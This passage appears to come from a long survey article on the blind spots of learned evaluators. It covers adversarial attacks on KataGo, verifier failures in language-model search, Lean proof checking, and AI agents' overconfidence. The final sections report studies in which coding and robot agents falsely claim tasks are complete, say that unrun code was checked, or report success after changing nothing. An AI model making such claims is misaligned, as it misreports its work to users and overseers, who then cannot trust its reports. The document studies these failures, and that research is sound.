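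Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used rings to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only on KataGo and treated both opponents as if they were KataGo. An ordinary player of the adversary's strength would win practically no games against either program.

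When the researchers put the adversary on KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked as a novice. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because under Elo a player who beats a stronger opponent should also tend to beat a weaker one. KataGo's rating summarises its results against the opponents it has met, few of whom would have tried to build a ring.

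### Why rings are hard to judge

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties in a way that fails on a ring. KataGo's network was convolutional, like AlphaZero's, so it could count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone and adding new liberties along the way. This works on a chain or a branching group, but on a ring the total can come back to where it started and include the same liberties again. The network might then count eight liberties for a ring that has four, and judge the group much safer than it is.

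An ordinary program avoids this by keeping a list of the points it has already counted. A network would have to learn to do something similar, but Wu estimates that rings affect the result in fewer than one in a thousand games. Training would therefore almost never penalize a method that is wrong only about rings.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself affects KataGo's evaluation. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. In the clearest pairs, the change had almost no effect on the score, the groups' safety or the best next moves, but it dramatically changed the evaluation in many versions of KataGo. Steingrimsson used the same kind of causal test on chess fortresses.

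Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in two or three channels of layer 26. A channel is a set of values, one for each point on the board. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that the mistake shows up in these channels, but the researchers warn that it may begin in an earlier layer. The finding also doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

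*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer-based Go program trained entirely through self-play also misjudged circular groups, even on an 11-by-11 board. A transformer connects all points directly, so this suggests that passing information between neighbours is not the whole problem. With 32,768 visits the program played at about the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals.

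The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has no opponent that tries to exploit its mistakes. Wu's idea about counting could still be partly right, since a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in nearly all its training games. Switching to transformers didn't solve the problem in Go, which is a reason for caution about crediting the same switch for Leela's later success with a chess fortress.

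### Training on the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about eight in every 10,000 of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. He spent several hours adding examples by hand, including the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search, and only 5.9% against KataGo without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, for about half as long again as its original training. It won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Its wins still involved a ring, now at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

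Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tried two other defences. In the table, "added positions" refers to KataGo's official training. By then, a few tenths of a percent of its training games used rings.

| Defence | New attack | Visits of the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
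| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

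KataGo was still vulnerable in May 2024, after another five months of added positions, which by then included examples from the previous attacks. The higher figures for May 2024 don't show that it had become easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, makes that move illegal, and one of the attacker's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. Superko rarely affects a game, so the network has few chances to learn when it matters, and the same may be true of the no-progress counter in Leela's network.

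In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. In each round, it soon won more than 95% of games against that round's attacker if it used some search. A newly trained attacker then beat the final version of KataGo 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation spent on training that version. This attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some attacks depend on KataGo's search being shallow. The attacker from the final round still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

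Training the attackers for this defence took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The final version lost 66% of its normal games against the original KataGo, a difference of about 115 Elo points. A developer who chose between the two by ordinary match results would reject the version that was harder to exploit.

The attack on the transformer needed comparatively more computation. The attacker's total training took more than four times as much as the transformer's, although most of that was the earlier training against KataGo. Without new training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

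The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the answer is nearly always to capture the inside group in time. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on but failed on others, much as AlphaZero's training on one kind of fortress barely helped with another. An attacker needs only one variation of the fight around a ring that the training missed, and Wu points out that there are an enormous number, depending on the eyes and liberties of each group involved.

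Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, training with a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is being attacked. All their attackers trained against a fixed copy of the program, so one that changed after each loss would be harder to exploit, though nobody has shown that this would be enough.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

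No published attack seems to have tested KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks on circular groups. Training has continued, and by the summer of 2026 KataGo also supported transformers. The positions added to its training may have made attacks harder, but the results up to May 2024 give no reason to assume that they have removed the weakness.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in each game. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin avoided large fights in the deciding game and concentrated on secure territory. The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning before the first move, and his achievement was to keep that lead against KataGo by playing ordinary Go. His win is therefore not evidence about KataGo's blind spot for circular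 groups, which Pelrine had used to win after giving the program nine stones.

### How a ring differs from a fortress

A circular group can turn a won game into a loss, while steering a chess engine into a fortress gains at most a draw. The circular-group attack also works in game after game. To exploit a fortress, a chess player would have to reach a suitable pawn structure against an engine that plays much better in other positions. Nobody seems to have trained a chess program to do this the way Wang and colleagues trained their Go program, so it is unknown how often it would succeed.

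The error also becomes visible sooner in Go than in a chess fortress. The attacker can force the capture within about eight moves of KataGo's last chance to save the group, and the evaluator scores the position correctly once the stones are removed. The minimax floor from chess doesn't apply, because KataGo can't keep the game in positions that it scores as won. In this respect a circular group is closer to Plaskett's puzzle, where a forced win lay beyond the search horizon.

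More search helps in some positions because it reaches the capture. Low values then enter the average, and KataGo may change its move. Its correction for repeated local errors can also take effect at that point. But if the network treats the ring as safe, the moves that surround it look pointless, and the search may give them few visits. This is a likely reason why a billion visits weren't enough in the five hardest positions.

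Blass suggested playing the position out for chess fortresses, but that could fail here because KataGo, playing both sides, may never try to capture the ring. The game would then end in the expected win and seem to confirm the 99% estimate. A useful play-out needs an opponent that judges rings differently, such as the trained adversary or a person who knows the attack. Even such a game tests only the weaknesses that the opponent knows how to exploit. For example, KataGo's users hadn't reported the first adversary's passing trick in the three years since the program's release, though it had been available all along.

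## Language models searched against a learned verifier

A language model can also search using a learned verifier. It chooses its words partly at random, so it can write many different answers to the same question. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, the verifier scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The verifier is often a reward model, a neural network trained on examples to predict which answers are correct or which people would prefer.

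A tree search also scores unfinished answers. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps and the verifier scores them. The program then keeps the best few and has the model continue from each. The score of an unfinished answer serves the same purpose as a static evaluation in chess.

The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate or a draw, but usually no rule shows whether a language model's finished answer is right. The program can then judge the answer only by the verifier's score.

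### How often an accepted answer is right

The simplest kind of verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, from 14.5% with one sample to 79% with ten and 99% with thirty, but the chance that an accepted answer is correct remains 69%.

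*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives the general formula. If p is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then an accepted answer is right with probability

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it to compare the harm from the two kinds of error. On a harder question, where only one answer in a thousand is correct, the same verifier accepts about 50 wrong answers for every correct one, so only about 2% of the answers it accepts are correct. For that share to reach 90%, the verifier could accept no more than one in about 9,000 wrong answers.

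Real verifiers also tend to be worse on hard questions. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) tested learned verifiers on problems that a model solved less than 20% of the time. The verifiers scored a right answer above a wrong one in only 44% to 52% of comparisons, no better than guessing. With these verifiers, no way of dividing the computing budget solved more than about 1% of the problems from GPQA, a science test.

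In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often incorrect programs written by language models passed a verifier. The verifier was the ordinary tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. A much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs worked. In one task, a program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. The error passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

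Weaker models produced more of these false successes. Even with unlimited sampling, some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many samples are worth taking if a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as +1 and an accepted wrong one as −c. An accepted program is worth using only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. When c was 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. When c was high enough, the best number was zero.

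A best number of samples can exist because a set of tasks contains both easy and hard ones. Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly one time in ten and the other half one time in a thousand, with the same verifier as before. After one sample per question, 52% of the accepted answers are right. If the model keeps sampling until the verifier has accepted an answer to every question, that share falls to 35%, because the extra accepted answers are mostly wrong answers to hard questions. For some of the models Stroebl and colleagues tested, this decline was slow, and many more samples were worthwhile when c was low.

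### Selecting for the verifier's mistakes

Sampling more answers to any single question does not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, much as deeper search does not remove the minimax floor in a fortress. But when only the highest-scoring answer is picked, sampling more answers is likely to make the winner more overrated, because an answer can score highest either by being good or by being overrated.

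Suppose all the answers are equally good and the verifier's scores are off by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 25 and the best of 1,000 about 32. The winning score keeps rising while the quality stays the same. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

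√(V(1 − λ)) · m_n,

where V is the variance of the verifier's error and m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The number λ is 0 when all the answers are equally good and approaches 1 when real differences in quality account for most of the variation in scores.

The winner's curse makes the chosen answer's score too high, but it doesn't necessarily make that answer worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether it does. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the large model's judgements about which of two answers was better. The small models then chose among a language model's answers, and the researchers used the large model's scores to measure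 how good the chosen answers were.

As n grew, the small models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. The gain in the true score followed the curve

R = d(a − bd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is gone. Since d grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, it can take a great many samples to get there. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

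Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the effect of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Random errors of the same typical size for every answer can't explain the fall in the true score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of an answer's lead in score is real. An answer that scores 4 points above average would be 2 points better, and one that scores 6 points above would be 3 points better. More sampling would keep raising the true score, though by less than the verifier's score. Gao and colleagues pointed this out and concluded that something else must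 cause the fall.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for questions with a definite answer. Suppose right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the average matters most and the verifier usually picks a right answer. With many samples, the winner is an extreme case, and the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. The change comes at roughly

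n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. So a small difference in the verifier can decide whether oversampling is a practical problem.

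Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers per pair and six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, as the explanation requires.

The paper also proposes a rule for when to stop sampling. After at least 32 answers, a program fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the curve with the higher average as representing the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. With the reward model that had the most trouble, the rule saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where more sampling lowered it. The rule doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it depends on their having the higher average score. If the verifier consistently gives a wrong answer higher scores, as a chess evaluator does when it scores a fortress as a win, the program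 will treat the wrong answers as correct.

### How common the decline is

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that more sampling rarely did harm in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, 65 combinations in all, with 32 answers per question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra tests.

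Accuracy with one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, was highest with two samples and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others made the results worse from the second sample on. By 32 samples, accuracy had fallen 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, a far larger model.

These results don't conflict with those of Yano and colleagues, because a decline that starts at 3,000 samples can't show up in a test with 32 samples. Gui and colleagues make the same point about their data. With 64 samples, about half of the winning answers come from the top 1% of scores, and a flaw that affects only the top 0.1% would start to matter at around 1,000 samples.

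The effect of more sampling also depends on what kind of errors the verifier makes. If the errors don't depend on an answer's quality and very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, more sampling keeps helping. If large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. It can be even worse if the verifier makes its largest errors on bad answers.

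Gui and colleagues propose limiting n, the number of samples. They used half of the data to find the limit and the other half to test it. Compared with always taking 32 samples, this gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, but less than one point on average over all 65. Finding the limit requires questions with known answers. A simpler measurement on the same kind of data, how often the verifier ranks a right answer above a wrong one, predicted the problem about as well.

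### Search over unfinished solutions

A verifier can also harm a tree search by discarding a good partial solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on school and competition mathematics, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. One type of verifier predicted whether an unfinished solution would lead to the right answer, and the other, a process reward model, rated individual steps.

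Beam search did better with one finished solution per problem, by more than 20% in one test, but worse with 32, by about 5% to 30% depending on the test. It fell further behind on harder problems. With the first type of verifier, it was 3.1% behind on the easiest competition problems and 23.9% behind on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, beam search was 32.8% behind on problems at that level.

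They then checked where the first type of verifier had gone wrong by having the model complete each unfinished solution several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the verifier had at some step discarded every path that could still have led to the right answer. Independent sampling avoids this because it finishes every solution it starts.

The comparison favours independent sampling in one respect, because it counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct, while a user would still have to find the correct one. However, beam search used more computation for the same number of finished solutions, because it wrote eight candidates per step for each path it kept.

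Beam search still solved more problems as the number of finished solutions grew, but more slowly than independent sampling did. When Yu and colleagues kept the number of paths at eight and had the verifier choose them from more candidates, the results didn't improve and sometimes got worse. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that, when scores were deliberately corrupted, beam search lost more accuracy than a sampling-based method, especially on science questions.

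In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested one language model with its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They evaluated the answer a user would get.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight, by the score of the finished solution | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Most common of eight answers | 71.4% |
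| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always continuing the unfinished solution with the highest score | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight answers correct | 79.8% |

No tree search beat best-of-eight, although the tree searches used considerably more compute. A perfect verifier could have gained about seven points from the same eight answers (last row).

The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. A chess search chooses a move using evaluations of later positions, whereas beam search uses early, less reliable scores to decide which solutions the model may finish. The version of Monte Carlo tree search in this test used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked best among the tree searches on average.

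### Verifiers that reason or run tests

A verifier can also be a language model that writes out a check of the answer before giving a verdict. This may catch mistakes that a simple score misses, but it takes much more compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared such a verifier with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. A check could be twice as long as the solution, so a solution with 32 checks took 65 times as much compute as one without.

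On a sample of 128 competition problems, the reasoning verifier needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, or about five problems at most. The advantage was greatest on hard problems, where the relative improvement was up to 30%. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. It can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, since more votes only make that answer look more certain. The reasoning verifier was a retrained copy of the model that wrote the solutions, so the two may have shared some blind spots.

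Weighting each vote by a simple verifier's score takes less computation. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), two such methods beat a reasoning verifier by 6.1% and 2.5% within the same practical computing budget.

A verifier for software can run the program. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes one model that writes tests and runs them on each proposed bug fix, and another that only reads the work and scores it. Together they selected better fixes than either did alone. A more recent verifier, in *SWE-World* (2026), predicts a detailed test report without running the program. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% and 59.6% for two earlier verifiers. Such verifiers still miss many good fixes. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), choosing among 32 attempts raised the success rate by up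 to 7.9%, but the chosen attempts still fell well short of the best available ones.

These gains show how well a verifier ranks attempts, but not whether its scores are reliable. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that accuracy and calibration matter as much as ranking. A verifier could rank eight attempts correctly and still give each about a 95% chance of being correct when none of them works. The user would then receive the best of the eight and wrongly believe that the bug was fixed.

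### Exact checkers

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, f in the earlier formula is 0, and an accepted answer is right however rare correct answers are. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, comes close to this. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 3,000 attempts will produce a correct proof 95% of the time. A learned evaluator can still guide the search, and its mistakes waste time but can't get a false proof accepted. A tablebase gives a chess engine the same kind of certainty.

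In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to check by hand. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. One independent checker got through the whole exported proof in 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

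The communities certified both that Lean's kernel accepts the code and that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. The second check matters because Lean can correctly verify a proof of something else. The article *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on the Xena blog (2026) describes this problem in some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. It later withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

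A program can do part of this comparison. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called Comparator guarantees that a proof is of the given statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. People still have to check that the statement means what they intend.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The theorem that Lean checked is unaffected, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

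The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models helped uncover several in Lean and other proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. The main protection is to run several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now has 36 of them. Breitner also wrote a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, and the communities used it to check the Riemann proof.

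Exact checking works only where someone can state precisely what counts as a correct answer. People who ask a model to fix a bug have rarely written down what the program should do in every case. The closest thing to an exact checker is then a set of tests, which a wrong program can still pass.

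## AI agents that overestimate their own chances

Without an exact checker, the only judgement that a task is done often comes from the model that did it. This matters most for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, for example to read files, edit code or run commands. A user can ask an agent for its probability of success before, during or after the work. The answer is a value estimate, like the winning chances a chess engine reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the aim as

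c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where c_t is the agent's stated confidence at step t, h_t is everything that has happened so far, and Y is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it doesn't.

In tests on coding tasks, AI agents' estimates of their chances of success often didn't become more accurate as they worked, even though an agent learns more about a task as it goes. These estimates should improve with work, much as a chess score should improve with deeper search.

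### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and had to estimate its chance of success after every call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so. Models that reason at length before answering did about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

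An agent can be too optimistic on average and still give higher forecasts to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only four of the ten models ranked their tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' ranking improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they failed too.

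In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. In a second kind of review, it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

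| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts fell during the work by about the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail, so the lower numbers didn't help to identify the failures. Stockfish's damping has a similar weakness, since it lowers the scores of both fortresses and slow wins. Once the second copy was given a finished change, its confidence rose again.

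The ordinary review had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. Forecasts made before the work began scored slightly higher for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, even though they used less information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that a finished change looks plausible and distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. In one task, a website's search results left out an identifier, and the agent added a line to fetch it. The ordinary review put the chance that the fix was right at 85%. The review that looked for bugs found that a later part of the program would still drop the identifier and put the chance at 25%, and the fix failed. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

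All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones solve many more tasks. That improvement alone can make overconfidence disappear from the averages. If a model forecasts 75% for every task and its success rate rises from 35% to 75%, its average forecast becomes correct, but you still can't tell from the forecasts which quarter of the tasks it will fail.

Overconfidence also affects what agents choose to do. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve any given task. Even after seeing the results of the contracts they had accepted, all the models kept predicting success rates above 50%. Their decisions were largely consistent with these forecasts, but poor because the forecasts were too high. The Sonnet models and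 GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and made more profit, although they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result,

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − Y_i)²,

so lower is better. If a task's true chance of success is p, a forecast of c has an expected score of

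p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when c = p. A forecaster therefore gets its best expected score by stating its true estimate. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT scored 0.40 in the ordinary review, Gemini 0.65 and Claude 0.36. All three models also scored worse than 0.25 on forecasts made before the work and on those made after a search for bugs.

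Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into groups, often ten, such as 0–10% and 90–100%. For each group, it compares the average forecast with the share of tasks that succeeded, and then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |average forecast in group b − success rate in group b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in the group. The weighting means that a large error on a few tasks hardly shows.

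Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and forecasts a 95% chance of success for 400 of them. Of those 400, 20 are hopeless, perhaps because they need a password the agent doesn't have. The other 380 succeed 95% of the time, so 361 of the 400 succeed, or 90.25%, which is 4.75 points below the forecast. Since the group is 40% of all tasks, it adds only 1.9 points to the overall calibration error, even though the forecast for each hopeless task is wrong by 95 points. The Brier score rises by only about 0.017.

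The error may not show up in the ECE at all. If the agent solves all of the other 380 tasks, exactly 95% of the 400 succeed and the group's calibration error is zero, even though the 20 hopeless tasks still have a forecast of 95%.

Adjusting the forecasts afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Lowering every 95% forecast to 90.25% would remove the calibration error in the first example, but the hopeless tasks would still get a forecast of 90.25%. Kaddour and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated forecasts to actual success rates. It reduced GPT's ECE after the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of the tasks, and GPT's AUROC was only 0.58. A forecast of 35% for every task would have been about as well calibrated.

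To find the 20 tasks, a developer has to group tasks by something other than the forecast, such as whether they need a password. To choose that grouping, the developer has to suspect the cause already or examine individual failures. A random test of 100 tasks would contain two hopeless tasks on average, and about one test in eight would contain none.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole task. If an agent is correctly 99% confident in each of 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore measures calibration over the whole sequence, using the last, average or lowest confidence. The lowest is meant for tasks that one bad step can ruin, but it doesn't flag a bad step that the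 agent was confident about.

### Training an agent to forecast

Hathidara trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its own results. At every step, the reward included

1 − (c − Y)²,

which uses the same squared error as AlphaZero's training did, with the agent's final success or failure in place of the result of a game. The model worked in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Training reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

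The trained model mostly learned to predict which tasks were too hard for it, often from the first step. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give the agent than for deciding when to stop an attempt.

In a separate test on recorded attempts, the agent's trained confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in a text adventure environment and 0.85 in a simulated shop. A simple predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output did better in the first two environments, at 0.79 and 0.86, and worse in the shop, at 0.80.

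Predicting failure early is also hard in longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty measure on agents doing extended research and found them of limited use before the end, by which time most of the money has been spent.

### Claims that the work is done

An agent that stops and reports success is in effect forecasting a chance of success close to 100%. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared such claims with an independent check for three agent configurations controlling robots, with 75 attempts each. The agents claimed success in 120 of the 126 successful attempts. Of the 99 failed attempts, they recognised only 40 as failures, claimed success in 27 and made no claim in the rest.

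Two widely used coding agents did worse on other robot tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh model given only the last images the agent had received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents often already had the information they needed. Telling the agents when an action had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

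A second model can therefore be useful as a judge, but its value also depends on how often it rejects true claims. About 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false. If the judge caught 70% of those and wrongly rejected 10% of the true claims, it would reject about 18 false claims and 7 true ones out of every 100. About 10% of the claims it accepted would still be false.

Models that judge agents' work can make the same mistakes as the agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can check the outcome in the apps' databases. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures ended with a false claim of success. Some agents read the data, changed nothing and reported that the job was done. The judge models tended to treat confident closing messages and long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence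 of success. Simple text classifiers detected the false claims reliably, but only within the set of tasks they had been trained on.

Agreement among several models does not guarantee a correct prediction either. Kaddour and colleagues tested how well three models predicted whether an attempt would succeed. Before the work began, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

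An agent's admission of failure is easier to believe than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents against the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In four of the nine, the agent said its code worked or had been checked, although the code had never run in its final form. A user with limited time could therefore accept reports of failure and spend that time checking reports of success.

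*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary use. Of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated success. The sample leaves out every false claim that the user believed.

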